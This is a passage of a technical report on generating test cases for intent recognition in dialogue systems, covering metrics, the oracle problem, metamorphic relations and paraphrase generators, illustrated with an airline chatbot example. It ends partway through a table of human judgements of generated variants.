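# Test-Case Generation for Intent Recognition in Dialogue Systems

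## Intent recognition, its standard scores and the problem of the expected answer

A dialogue system is a program that people speak or type to in ordinary language. Many such systems complete tasks, such as reserving a flight or setting an alarm, and must first determine what the user wants. Each thing a user says or types is an *utterance*, and its purpose is its *intent*. A component called the *intent recogniser* chooses the intent from a list that the system supports. Test-case generation for intent recognition uses a program to turn known utterances into similar new ones, to find requests whose intent the recogniser gets wrong. Developers use the failures to estimate how well a system handles unfamiliar wording, and often to retrain it.

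This section uses the example of an airline chatbot with three intents: Book, Change and Cancel. It is a simplified version of AirlineBot, which Guichard, Ruane and colleagues trained on Microsoft's LUIS platform to recognise six kinds of airline query (*Assessing the Robustness of Conversational Agents using Paraphrases*, 2019).

### From an utterance to an intent

Task-based systems have mostly followed a design that goes back to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, call it the dominant industrial approach for over 30 years. The designer gives the system a *frame* for each task, made up of *slots* for the details the system needs before it can act. A flight frame has slots for origin, destination, date and time. The system should extract a domain (air travel), an intent (show flights) and values for all four slots from "Show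 me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday".

The domain and the intent together select the frame, so a mistake in either can do more damage than a mistake in a slot. If a user types "cancel my Tuesday flight to Boston" and the recogniser returns the intent Book, the chatbot may extract the date and the city correctly but still offer to sell the user a second ticket.

The simplest recognisers are handwritten rules. Jurafsky and Martin give an example that assigns the alarm-setting intent to utterances containing phrases such as "wake me" or "set an alarm". Such rules fail on any wording their writer did not foresee, and most systems instead learn from labelled sentences. In a typical architecture, a pretrained language model converts the words into vectors, and a classifier uses these to tag each word as the beginning of a slot value, the inside of one, or neither. The classifier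 also outputs the domain and intent at the end of the sentence.

To do so it computes a score for every intent, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of intent *i* = exp(score of *i*) / (sum of exp(score) over all intents)

In an invented example, "i want to scrap my ticket" scores 2.0 for Book, 0.5 for Change and 1.6 for Cancel. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35, which add up to 1. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) states the prediction rule for classifiers of this sort, which is to choose the class with the highest score. The chatbot therefore goes ahead with Book. Its answer doesn't show the 0.35 for Cancel, but a tester who logs the probabilities can still use it.

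### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Developers usually judge a recogniser on a *held-out test set*, meaning labelled utterances that they kept out of training. These normally come from the same source as the training data. Suppose the airline's set has 100 utterances and the chatbot produces the results below. (A table of this kind, with correct labels against assigned labels, is a confusion matrix.)

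| Correct intent | Recognised as Book | Recognised as Change | Recognised as Cancel | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book | 58 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Change | 4 | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| Cancel | 8 | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 17 | 13 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all utterances that the recogniser gets right:

accuracy = correct / all = (58 + 16 + 12) / 100 = 0.86

Accuracy pools all the intents, so the most common one dominates the score. Here, 60 of the 100 utterances are Book requests, so a chatbot that answered Book to everything would reach 0.60 but be useless to anyone who wants to cancel a ticket.

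Precision and recall are calculated for one intent at a time. For Cancel, a true positive (TP) is a Cancel utterance that the recogniser labels Cancel, a false positive (FP) is a non-Cancel utterance that it labels Cancel, and a false negative (FN) is a Cancel utterance that it labels something else. Here TP = 12, FP = 1 and FN = 8.

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 12 / 13 = 0.92

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 12 / 20 = 0.60

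F1 combines the two. It is their harmonic mean, as Hockenmaier, in *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, defines it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than their ordinary average is (0.76 here), so high precision cannot fully make up for poor recall. Where missed cancellations are worse than false ones, a developer can use the general form in *Text Classification* (2026), Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall). Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight and lowers the Cancel score to 0.65.

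| Intent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Change | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cancel | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

When the chatbot starts a cancellation, the person nearly always wanted one, but 8 of the 20 people who wanted to cancel end up in the booking dialogue. In total, 12 of the 14 errors are requests misclassified as Book, which is why Book has the lowest precision of the three intents.

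These per-intent scores improve on accuracy but have two limits. The sample has only 20 Cancel utterances, so each one moves recall by 0.05 and the 0.60 is a rough estimate. More importantly, the scores describe only these 100 utterances and others like them. If everyone in the sample who wanted to cancel wrote "cancel", no score computed from it can show how the chatbot handles "scrap" or "call off".

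### The oracle problem

The obvious remedy is to test with more utterances. A program can generate thousands of them in seconds, but someone still has to decide the correct intent for each one.

In software testing, a *test oracle* is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and the difficulty of obtaining one is called the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. They point out that researchers had by then spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, with many advances, none of which addressed how to check the outputs. If there is no specification precise enough for a program to use, a person has to check the outputs, and that labour limits how much can be tested.

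Intent recognition fits this description well, because no formula maps "my plans fell through, so I won't be needing the seat" to Cancel, and a competent speaker has to read it and decide. The same intent label can be reused for the next version of the chatbot. Free-text replies are harder to check, because each new version may phrase its answer differently. In *An Automated Testing Framework for Conversational Agents*, Atefi and Alipour (2019) tried to automate this check with a Python prototype. A developer still has to write the expected reply. The program represents the expected and actual replies as averages of word vectors (lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning near each other) and accepts the actual reply if their similarity reaches a threshold, 0.5 by default. Atefi and Alipour list oracles for natural language as one of two main threats to fully automatic testing of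 such agents.

### Deriving the expected answer from a known one

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test software in general without a full oracle. They observed that testers rarely look again at a test that passes, even though its input and apparently correct output can often be used to work out what the program should return for a related input.

One example from Chen and colleagues is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The list is 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, and the program has a bug that makes it skip an element after some of the splits. A search for 25 still correctly returns position 6, so an ordinary tester would move on. Chen and colleagues also search for the two neighbours. If 25 is at position 6, then 18 has to be at position 5 and 40 at position 7, and searching for either one exposes the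 bug.

A rule of this type, called a *metamorphic relation*, specifies how the output should change, or that it should stay the same, when the tester alters the input in a given way. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it, for a program that computes a function *f* from inputs X to outputs Y, as a relation R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ over two or more inputs and their outputs that a correct program must satisfy. Intent testing mostly needs relations over two inputs, a *seed* *x* (an existing utterance whose intent is known) and a *variant* *x′* that a program makes from it.

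The most common relation for intents requires the answer to stay the same, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*). "I want to cancel my ticket" and "i want to scrap my ticket" are both cancellations, so the recogniser should return Cancel for both. Atefi and Alipour found a violation in the Google Assistant of 2017. When the user said "OK Google, what time is it?", the assistant gave the time, but when the user said "OK Google" twice before the same question, it recommended a mobile app. A tester can recognise this fault without knowing the correct time.

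Other relations require the output to change. If the tester replaces "cancel" with "book" in "cancel a flight to Boston", the intent has to become Book. If the tester replaces Boston with Denver, the intent has to stay Cancel while the destination slot changes to Denver. Negation is harder to test, because "don't cancel my flight" should no longer come out as Cancel, but it is unclear which of the three intents it should get, so the relation can only rule out Cancel. Relations that require a change are needed because a chatbot that answers Book to everything satisfies every same-intent relation.

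Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if whatever it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. Checking that the answers for a seed and its variant agree is complete if the variant keeps the seed's meaning, since a correct recogniser would pass. The check is not sound, because the recogniser might return Book for both "cancel" and "scrap", and the two wrong answers would agree. If the seed is labelled, the tester can catch this error by comparing the variant's intent with the label. For unlabelled requests from a live system, the tester can check only for agreement.

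The proviso about meaning matters because a thesaurus may list "offset" as a synonym of "cancel", but a recogniser that fails on "i want to offset my ticket" has arguably done nothing wrong. Metamorphic testing replaces the question of what an arbitrary utterance means with the question of whether an edit preserved a known meaning. The second question is usually easier, but a person may still have to answer it.

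### From 1998 to dialogue systems

The idea took about twenty years to reach chatbots in this form. *BoTest* (2018), by Ruane, Faure and colleagues, took inputs that an agent already recognised correctly and altered them to stress the agent. It used the agent's normal output for the original input as the expected output for the altered version. The demonstration was small and used ChitChatBot, an agent purpose-built for casual conversation.

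Guichard and colleagues, an overlapping group, then concentrated on paraphrases and intents. They tested only agents whose state after each query shows which intent they recognised. They describe their approach as related to metamorphic testing but without a formal step for identifying relations, though in practice they relied on the relation that a paraphrase keeps its intent. On 60 new utterances from a public survey, AirlineBot had a recall of 0.80 for cancellations. On paraphrases of its own training utterances that used informal vocabulary, recall for the same intent fell to 0.26 because of verbs such as "nix", "scrub" and "axe". The 0.80 is based on only ten cancellations, and it is unclear how many airline customers write "nix my flight". Still, a gap of that size is hard to attribute to noise, and the ordinary test set showed little sign of the problem.

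*DialTest* (2021), a tool from Nanjing University, extended this kind of testing to slots as well as intents. It tested recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then common in voice assistants, and used the recogniser's probabilities to guide the search towards utterances it was likely to get wrong. Its developers report finding hundreds of errors and describe a case study on an industrial system. Later work tested large language models and longer conversations. *MORTAR* (2024), for instance, applies metamorphic relations to dialogues of several turns. In 2026 Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies that either apply metamorphic testing to large language models or use the models to support metamorphic testing.

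The literature on this kind of testing is largely separate from the literature on scoring with labelled data. Li, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Quality Assurance Research of Dialogue Systems*, remark that researchers rarely survey the two together.

### The steps of the process

Zheng and colleagues divide metamorphic testing into four phases: obtaining source inputs, transforming them, running the system and checking the relation. With language, the transformed inputs also need checking before the system runs, because a transformation that is harmless in one sentence can ruin another. Any failures are worth keeping after the test.

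1. Choose a seed with a known intent, such as "i want to cancel my ticket", labelled Cancel.
2. Apply a transformation, for example replacing a word with a synonym, to get the variant "i want to scrap my ticket".
3. Check that a competent speaker would understand the variant and give it the expected intent. Discard it if not.
4. Run the recogniser on the variant and record the intent it returns, along with the probabilities if they are available.
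5. Score the result. An intent other than Cancel is a failure, and the share of variants that the recogniser gets right, among those from seeds it got right, is the robustness score.
6. Reuse the failures, either as training examples with their correct labels or as a regression suite to run against the next version of the chatbot.

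## How similar utterances are generated

Most transformations are meant to leave the expected output unchanged. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists synonym substitution, word insertion, back-translation and swapped characters among these, and added negation as one that should change the output. Every transformation sometimes produces a sentence that has an unintended meaning or none, and the kind of error depends on how the transformation works.

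This section compares the tools using one seed, "I need to cancel my flight to Cambridge", which has the intent CancelFlight and Cambridge in the destination slot. All variants of this seed are examples written for this report, not output from the tools.

### Replacing one word with a synonym

Guichard and colleagues' generator mainly varies vocabulary, because they expected new words to reveal more than a new word order. They reasoned that an agent cannot connect two synonyms unless both appeared in its training data or a developer handled the case by hand. This was truer of agents in 2019 than of recognisers built on large pretrained models, which have already learned some synonyms. The researchers also preferred rules to a learned paraphraser because a tester can then trace a failure back to the word that changed.

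Their generator works as follows:

1. Convert the utterance to lower case, split it into words and tag each word's part of speech. A parser picks out phrasal verbs, so that "call off" counts as one item.
2. Skip punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "to" and "my"), and reduce the remaining words to their dictionary forms. In the seed this leaves "need", "cancel", "flight" and "cambridge".
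3. Look up each of these in WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, and collect the synonyms.
4. Inflect each synonym to match the original, for instance by adding a plural or verb ending, and correct "a" to "an" where necessary.
5. Substitute the synonyms one at a time, so that every candidate differs from the seed in a single word or phrasal verb.
6. Score the candidates and discard those below a threshold.

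The seed gives candidates such as "i need to call off my flight to cambridge", but also "i need to offset my flight to cambridge", which uses the wrong sense of "cancel". The scoring step is supposed to separate the two. It uses six measures:

| Measure | Score for a candidate | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors | Average similarity between the new word and the content words of the utterance | 77 |
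| Language model | Probability of the whole sentence, from a model of five-word sequences | 59 |
| Word-sense disambiguation | 1 if the synonym fits the most probable sense of the replaced word, otherwise 0 | 53 |
| Translation pivoting | 1 if the synonym appears when a program translates the utterance into French and back, otherwise 0 | 43 |
| Lexical frequency | Number of times the synonym turns up across senses and dictionaries | 18 |
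| Web search | Number of hits for the whole sentence | 13 |

The measures have different scales, so Guichard and colleagues rescale each to run from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best, and then add them up:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

total score = sum of (weight × rescaled score) over the six measures

The program drops candidates that score below 0.59. The weights add up to 263, so the threshold presumably applies to the total divided by 263, although the published formula omits this division. As an example with invented numbers, suppose "call off" has rescaled scores of 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.8, in the order of the table. Its total is 218.3, or 0.83 after division, so the program keeps it. If "offset" has scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.2, its result after division is 0.22, and the program drops it.

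Guichard and colleagues set the weights with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies sets of weights and keeps the best performers. They trained it on fluent speakers' judgements of which candidates were acceptable, and optimised for precision alone. With the resulting weights, about four in ten of the candidates the system kept were still unacceptable (a precision of 0.61), and it kept only 15% of the acceptable ones. Guichard and colleagues therefore later had people choose from the ten best candidates.

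For informal language, Guichard and colleagues replaced WordNet with the Oxford Online Thesaurus, which labels synonyms by register ("informal", "archaic") and region. The program keeps only synonyms with the wanted label, which turns the seed into "i need to axe my flight to cambridge". This version skips the word-sense measure because they could not retrieve the definitions the measure needs, so it has less protection against synonyms for the wrong sense of a word.

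Synonym replacement is good at finding words that are missing from the training data. In AirlineBot, these included "delete" and "invalidate" for cancelling and "switch", "shift" and "alter" for changing a booking. Guichard and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether a recogniser should accept all of these, but note that non-native speakers may well use them. Another weakness is uneven coverage. From ten seeds per intent, the generic and informal versions together produced 80 variants for CancelFlight but only 27 for FindFlight, so how thoroughly they test an intent depends partly on how many synonyms a dictionary lists.

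### Random edits and typing errors

Synonym lookup is also part of LAUG, a toolkit that Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*. LAUG's four methods are word perturbation, paraphrasing, simulated speech recognition and simulated disfluency. None needs access to the recogniser's internals.

Word perturbation uses four random operations from Easy Data Augmentation, an earlier technique, and adds a fifth for slots. *Evaluation and Improvement of Fault Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same four operations to prompts and defines their steps. By default, its synonym operation replaces one word.

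| Operation | Steps | Constructed variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym replacement | Pick a word at random and replace it with a WordNet synonym | I need to scrub my flight to Cambridge |
| Random insertion | Pick a word at random and insert a synonym of it elsewhere | I need require to cancel my flight to Cambridge |
| Random swap | Exchange two words | I cancel to need my flight to Cambridge |
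| Random deletion | Draw a number between 0 and 1 for every word and delete the word if the number is below a threshold | I need cancel my flight to Cambridge |
| Slot value replacement | Replace a slot value with another of the same type and update the label | I need to cancel my flight to Liverpool |

The first four operations don't change slot values, so the expected answer stays the same. However, LAUG doesn't protect the word that expresses the intent. With a deletion threshold of 0.1 and seven unprotected words in the seed, 48% of runs delete nothing (0.9⁷), and 10% delete "cancel", which leaves "I need to my flight to Cambridge" or something shorter. Nobody could recover the intent from that. A tester of intent recognition should exempt "cancel" from deletion but still allow synonyms for it.

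Random edits can show that a recogniser depends on a small word or on exact word order. A hurried typist or a learner of English might write "I need cancel my flight to Cambridge", so an error there matters. It's much less clear what a developer should do about a failure on "I cancel to need my flight to Cambridge".

Slot value replacement inserts values that the recogniser has not seen in training, taken from a database or the web. If changing the destination also changes the predicted intent, the recogniser has probably learned to associate particular cities with particular requests. Nice or Reading would be a harder test than Liverpool, because each is also an ordinary word.

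Typing errors change individual letters. *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets* (2021) used a program called butter-fingers, which turns "cheap" into "chesp", at thresholds of 0.02 and 0.05. If these are chances per letter, the 32 letters of the seed would contain 0.6 or 1.6 errors on average. One result could be "I need to csncel my flight to Cambridge". Most people can still read this, but a recogniser that splits unknown words into fragments may miss the one word it needs to identify the intent.

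Both kinds of random edit miss some common real-world noise. *On the robustness of goal oriented dialogue systems to real world noise* presents realistic test data with six types of noise for two public intent datasets, ATIS (air travel) and SNIPS (voice commands). Synonyms, abbreviations and morphological variants (different forms of the same word) remained difficult for models even after training on noisy data. For example, a user might write "cxl my flt to Cambridge" or "need cancellation of my flight to Cambridge". A tester has to generate these deliberately from a list of abbreviations or related word forms.

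### Back-translation and word insertion

*DialTest* combines synonym replacement with back-translation and word insertion, both of which depend on trained models.

In back-translation, a program translates the seed into another language and then back into English. "I need to cancel my flight to Cambridge" might come back as "I have to cancel my flight to Cambridge" or "I must cancel my Cambridge flight". Unlike thesaurus substitution, this changes the small words and the sentence structure together, and it may reveal that the recogniser relies on a stock opening such as "I need to". An ambiguous word in the other language can change the meaning. French *vol* means both "flight" and "theft", so a poor translator could return a request to cancel a theft.

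More often, back-translation leaves the utterance unchanged. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) compared several generators on six datasets, two of them with intent labels. Nearly all of their back-translations were valid, but around 80% were duplicates. They suggest translating through several languages to increase variety, though this costs more.

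*Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets* translates text through German and, as a safeguard, rejects any result whose length in characters differs from the original by more than 35%. For the 39-character seed, a variant would need between 26 and 52 characters. "Please cancel my Cambridge flight" passes, but "Cancel my flight", which has lost the destination, does not. The check accepted 99.8% of results for a set of news articles but only 78% for a set of task dialogues, probably because a few words make up a larger share of a short utterance.

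Word insertion uses a language model trained to fill gaps. In the version Cegin and colleagues tested, the program places a blank at a random point between two words, and the model supplies the most likely words for it. The seed might become "I need to cancel my return flight to Cambridge" or "I need to quickly cancel my flight to Cambridge". Such variants show whether harmless extra words cause the recogniser to misidentify the intent.

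The model chooses words that fit the sentence, but they can still change its meaning. For example, "I never need to cancel my flight to Cambridge" is fluent but is no longer a request to cancel. The risk is greater with word swap, a related method in which the blank replaces an existing word. If it replaces "cancel", then "catch", "book" and "change" are all plausible answers, and two of these are the names of other intents. In practice, Cegin and colleagues found that 95–97% of the results were valid and that the problems with both methods mostly involved named entities.

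### Writing a new utterance from the label

The paraphrasing method in LAUG starts from the label instead of the sentence. The label here is a *dialogue act*, which contains the domain, intent, slot names and slot values. For the seed it would be

flight { cancel (destination = Cambridge) }

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned SC-GPT, a language model that writes sentences from dialogue acts. It generates an utterance *x* for an act *y* one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

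p(x | y) = p(x₁ | y) × p(x₂ | x₁, y) × … × p(x_K | x₁, …, x_{K−1}, y)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the label and the preceding tokens. The calculation doesn't use the seed's wording, so the generated utterance can differ from the seed in nearly every word, as in "Hi, I won't be travelling to Cambridge after all, so please cancel my flight."

Later in a conversation, the same person might just say "Cancel the Cambridge one, please". Liu and colleagues wanted variants of both kinds, so they put an asterisk in the label when the user mentions a domain for the first time. The fine-tuned model learned the difference, and its utterances averaged 16.0 tokens with the asterisk and 12.7 without it. The short ones test whether a recogniser can use earlier turns, but they make poor test cases for one that processes a single utterance at a time.

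The model can also get details wrong, for instance by writing Oxford instead of Cambridge. LAUG therefore searches the new utterance for approximate matches to the slot values, restores any that the model altered, and discards utterances with missing or surplus information. The new utterance also loses anything the label does not record. If the seed were "I need to cancel my flight to Cambridge because my mother is ill", the act would be the same, so the new utterance would omit the reason and any difficulty it caused the recogniser.

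### Imitating speech

Many dialogue systems receive their text from a speech recogniser, which makes mistakes that typists don't. To simulate these mistakes, LAUG converts the seed into audio with Google's text-to-speech service and transcribes it with DeepSpeech2. In Liu and colleagues' examples, "leicester" becomes "lester", "for 3 people" becomes "free people" and "13:45" becomes "thirteen forty five". The seed could become "i need to cancel my flight to came bridge".

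In LAUG's test data, transcription errors changed only 15% of words but 41% of slot values, because names are easy to mishear. LAUG keeps each misheard name to test the recogniser on it, and uses approximate matching to locate it in the transcript. If the name has changed too much to find, LAUG deletes that part of the label. Errors in the verb are a bigger problem for an intent test, as when "cancel" becomes "counsel" in "i need to counsel my flight".

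Synthetic speech is clear and has no background noise, so the method covers errors caused by similar sounds better than those caused by accents or a bad telephone line. The errors also come from one particular speech recogniser, so a tester would do better to run the audio through the deployed system's recogniser.

Hesitations are a separate problem, because the transcript may be perfect and the sentence still messy. LAUG inserts four types of disfluency:

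| Type | Constructed variant |
| --- | --- |
| Pause | I need to um cancel my uh flight to Cambridge |
| Repeat | I, I need to cancel my, my flight to Cambridge |
| Restart | I just I need to cancel my flight to Cambridge |
| Repair | I need to cancel my flight to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge |

The program inserts pauses and repeated words where a model used by Liu and colleagues predicts a speaker would produce them. The model was trained on Switchboard, a collection of recorded human conversations. Liu and colleagues sampled fillers and correction phrases at the frequencies found in those conversations. No insertion can split a slot value, so "New York" never becomes "New um York".

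Liu and colleagues tested the four separately on two models, and repairs were the most damaging for both. A system that takes the first city it finds will choose Liverpool, although a human listener would choose Cambridge. LAUG applies repairs only to slot values, so it doesn't cover repairs to the intent, such as "I need to change, sorry I mean cancel, my flight to Cambridge". This sentence is just as natural and names two intents.

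### Training a generator on the recogniser's own errors

The methods described so far know nothing about how the recogniser's users talk. Le, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Adversarial Text Generation based on Seq2Seq models*, used unlabelled requests to a commercial voice assistant to train a generator for exactly this. Most of the team worked at Amazon. The procedure has five steps:

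1. Run the recogniser on the unlabelled requests and store its answers as provisional labels, called pseudo-labels.
2. Convert each request into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a model that places sentences of similar meaning close together, and find its nearest neighbours among requests with a different pseudo-label.
3. Keep a pair only if a separately trained classifier, the paraphrase detector, accepts the two requests as paraphrases.
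4. Fine-tune T5, a pretrained model that turns one text into another (a sequence-to-sequence model), on these pairs.
5. Give the fine-tuned model a new seed, generate several candidates, and keep those that pass the detector but change the recogniser's answer. Return the one closest to the seed.

The surviving pairs are violations of the same-intent relation that occurred in real use. In one pair, the recogniser assigned "Turn off the TV" to HomeAutomation and "Please turn off the TV now" to Wikipedia. The T5 model then learns which rewordings tend to produce such disagreements. If people often write "drop my flight" and the recogniser often classifies it as a booking, the model might reword the seed as "can you drop my cambridge flight".

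In an example from SNIPS, the generator changed "add this song to blues roots" to "add this tune to my blues playlist", and the recogniser classified the result as PlayMusic instead of AddToPlaylist. The older tools in the comparison produced stranger text. In a request to rate a book, TextFooler, which swaps synonyms, replaced "rate" with "rhythm" and "stars" with "celebs". DeepWordBug, which edits letters, generated "stZars".

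Le and colleagues measured realism by how much the variants' vocabulary overlapped with that of the unlabelled requests in MASSIVE, a multilingual intent dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, their generator scored 0.52 and the best of the four older tools scored 0.17. However, the generator had been trained on those same requests, which weakens this evidence of its realism.

The generator also gets details wrong. It turned "rate this textbook a zero" into "give this textbook a three", which keeps the intent but changes the rating. On SNIPS, the recogniser misclassified variants in 90% of attempts, but in only 12% once the variants also had to pass the paraphrase detector, so the method depends heavily on its detector. By the stricter measure, three of the four older tools did better on SNIPS, but the generator beat all four on the other three datasets. The method also needs a large supply of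 past requests, which a new chatbot does not have. Le and colleagues warn that developers must keep the generator up to date so that it stops using data that customers have deleted.

### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can paraphrase without any training on the tester's data. In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) repeated an earlier crowdsourcing study with GPT-3.5 in place of the workers. They used ten personal finance intents with three seeds each. They prompted the model to rephrase a seed five times and gave it the role of a crowdsourcing worker in a separate instruction. They requested 13 responses per seed, with a temperature of 1 (a setting that controls randomness) and a penalty for repeated words. This comes to 10 × 3 × 13 × 5 = 1,950 paraphrases in each of three rounds.

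In a second version of the experiment, later rounds banned words that had been too common in earlier paraphrases. For the seed, a ban on "cancel", "need" and "flight" might give "Please call off my trip to Cambridge". This technique, known as taboo words, made the vocabulary more varied:

| Source of paraphrases | Unique words, plain prompt | Unique words, with taboo words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd workers | 946 | 1,487 |
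| GPT-3.5 | 1,218 | 1,656 |

GPT-3.5 also used more varied sentence structures than the workers in both versions, although the taboo words did not increase this variety for the model. It still used taboo words in 167 of 1,950 paraphrases when three were banned and in 331 of 1,950 when six were banned.

GPT-3.5 produced plenty of new wording but left out much of the sloppiness of real users. It avoided slang and grammatical mistakes, and it never varied place names as crowd workers did, so "NY" never became "New York". About 5% of its paraphrases were stilted, such as "Which area has an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters?" for a question about where to find a bank. For the seed, the equivalent would be "I wish to request the annulment of my air travel arrangements to Cambridge". Falcon-40B, an open model of the time, did considerably worse and sometimes answered the seed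 instead of rephrasing it.

These are results for 2023 models and a very plain prompt, and more recent work asks for particular styles. A close recent parallel is *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026). An "intent" in that study is an operator's request for a certain level of service, not a label from a chatbot's list, but the problem of rewording a request without changing its purpose is the same. With help from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the researchers wrote three variants of each of 716 requests, 2,148 in all. Applied to the seed, their three types would look like this:

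| Type | Constructed variant |
| --- | --- |
| Wrapped in an opening and a closing sentence | I'm sorting out my travel plans. I need to cancel my flight to Cambridge. Thanks for taking care of it. |
| Reworded and reordered, with a sentence of background | My Cambridge flight is the one I need to cancel. It was for a family visit. |
| List with typing errors and shortcuts | flight: cambrige / cancel pls / thx |

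GPT-3.5 would not write text like this list unprompted. The background sentences may not contain numbers or metrics, and a program checks that every variant keeps the numbers and units of the original. A chatbot tester would need a similar rule against background that hints at another intent. For example, "It was for a family visit" is safe, but "I might go next week instead" suggests the ChangeFlight intent.

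*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to paraphrase conversation templates in separate calls, each listing the earlier paraphrases so that the model would avoid them. A pattern-matching program then confirmed that all placeholders remained. A tester can protect slot values in the same way, by sending "I need to cancel my flight to DESTINATION" and putting the city back after the check, so that the model cannot change Cambridge to Oxford unnoticed.

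Variety can also come from selecting among the generated candidates. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of instructions to robots, Claude Opus 5 wrote ten candidates per task in each of five styles, and a program picked seven of those that passed the filters. It used greedy max-min selection, which repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. This avoids near-identical paraphrases but also favours outliers, including bad paraphrases that got through the filters. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) also aims for a wide spread of meaning-preserving prompts, but not for lexical distance for its own sake.

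Refusals to paraphrase are a minor problem. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to rephrase benchmark questions, and the model refused 31 of 53,966 (0.06%), typically because of explicit language. The share would probably be higher for a customer service bot, because its test cases should include messages like those its angriest users send.

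### Cost, variety and control

Every family of methods is cheap to run, so cost is unlikely to decide which one a tester chooses. In a 2024 comparison, Cegin and colleagues estimated the cost of generating 15 variants for each of 100 seeds per label. Word insertion with a small model cost about $0.30 and took 40 minutes, back-translation cost about $3 and took 47 minutes, and GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 cost about $5 and took 70 minutes.

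Generating utterances is still cheap with stronger models. The robot study spent $3.22 on generating candidates. Its description implies that there were 2,000, which works out to about a sixth of a cent each, compared with five cents each for crowd workers in the older study. Having another model judge the candidates brought the total to $7.25, so checking them cost more than generating them. The gap is bound to be far wider when people do the checking.

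Differences in variety and control matter more. In LAUG's data, paraphrasing from the label changed 74% of the words, while word perturbation changed 16%. Changing more words gives more chances to find a failure but makes its cause less certain.

| Family | What the tester needs | Variety | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym replacement | A dictionary, ideally with senses and registers | Low, one word at a time | High, the changed word is known |
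| Random edits and typing errors | Almost nothing | Low, mostly noise | Over the edit, not over the meaning |
| Slot value replacement | Slot labels and a list of values | Only the details change | High |
| Back-translation | A translation system | Low, with many duplicates | Little |
| Word insertion | A small language model | Moderate | Over the position, not the word |
| Paraphrase from the label | Labelled dialogues for fine-tuning | High | Over intent and slots, not wording |
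| Simulated speech recognition | A speech synthesiser and recogniser | Limited to errors of hearing | Little |
| Simulated disfluency | Recordings of real speech | Low | High |
| Generator trained on live requests | Many past requests and the recogniser itself | High, within what users have said before | Little |
| Large language model | A prompt | High | Over style and slots, but not reliably |

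A tester can use one family of generators for variety and another for control. Suppose a language model writes "Could you scrap the Cambridge flight for me?" and the recogniser returns BookFlight. The cause may be the verb or the sentence frame. To find out which, the tester can change one at a time, running "I need to scrap my flight to Cambridge" and "Could you cancel the Cambridge flight for me?" If only the variant with "scrap" fails, the developer knows which word is missing from the training data. If both pass, the recogniser can handle each change alone but not the two together, and a generator that edits one word at a time would have missed the fault.

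## Checking that a generated utterance keeps its intent

Suppose a generator rewrites "I need to cancel my flight to Cambridge" and AirlineBot answers the new version with BookFlight. The recogniser may have failed, or the generator may have changed the intent. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, call the second case a false alarm, because the software returned the correct label for the new sentence but the tester still expected the old one and recorded an error.

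For instance, a gap-filling model might turn a seed utterance about cancelling a flight into "I need to book my flight to Cambridge". The tester can keep this variant with BookFlight as its expected intent, but it doesn't test how the recogniser handles cancellations.

Other variants, such as "I need to my flight to Cambridge", have no right answer because random deletion has removed the verb. Failing to return the original intent for such a variant is not a fault in the recogniser.

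The hardest variants to judge are those people disagree on. AirlineBot misinterpreted cancellations that used "delete" or "invalidate", and did worse with informal verbs such as "nix". Some speakers would understand "nix my flight" immediately, while others have never heard the word. "Invalidate my ticket" is clear, but it sounds more like something an airline does to a passenger. Whether AirlineBot is at fault depends on who its users are, so it can't be decided from the sentence alone.

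### How often people accept the variants

Guichard and colleagues asked four native or near-native English speakers to judge 60 variants made from 20 seeds. All 60 had already passed the generator's scoring step. Each judge read the variant, then the seed, and decided whether the variant was a valid paraphrase.

| Accepted by | Generic synonyms (45 variants) | Informal synonyms (15 variants) |
| --- | --- | --- |
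| All four judges | 7 (16%) | 3 (20%) |
| A majority | 12 (27%) | 6 (40%) |
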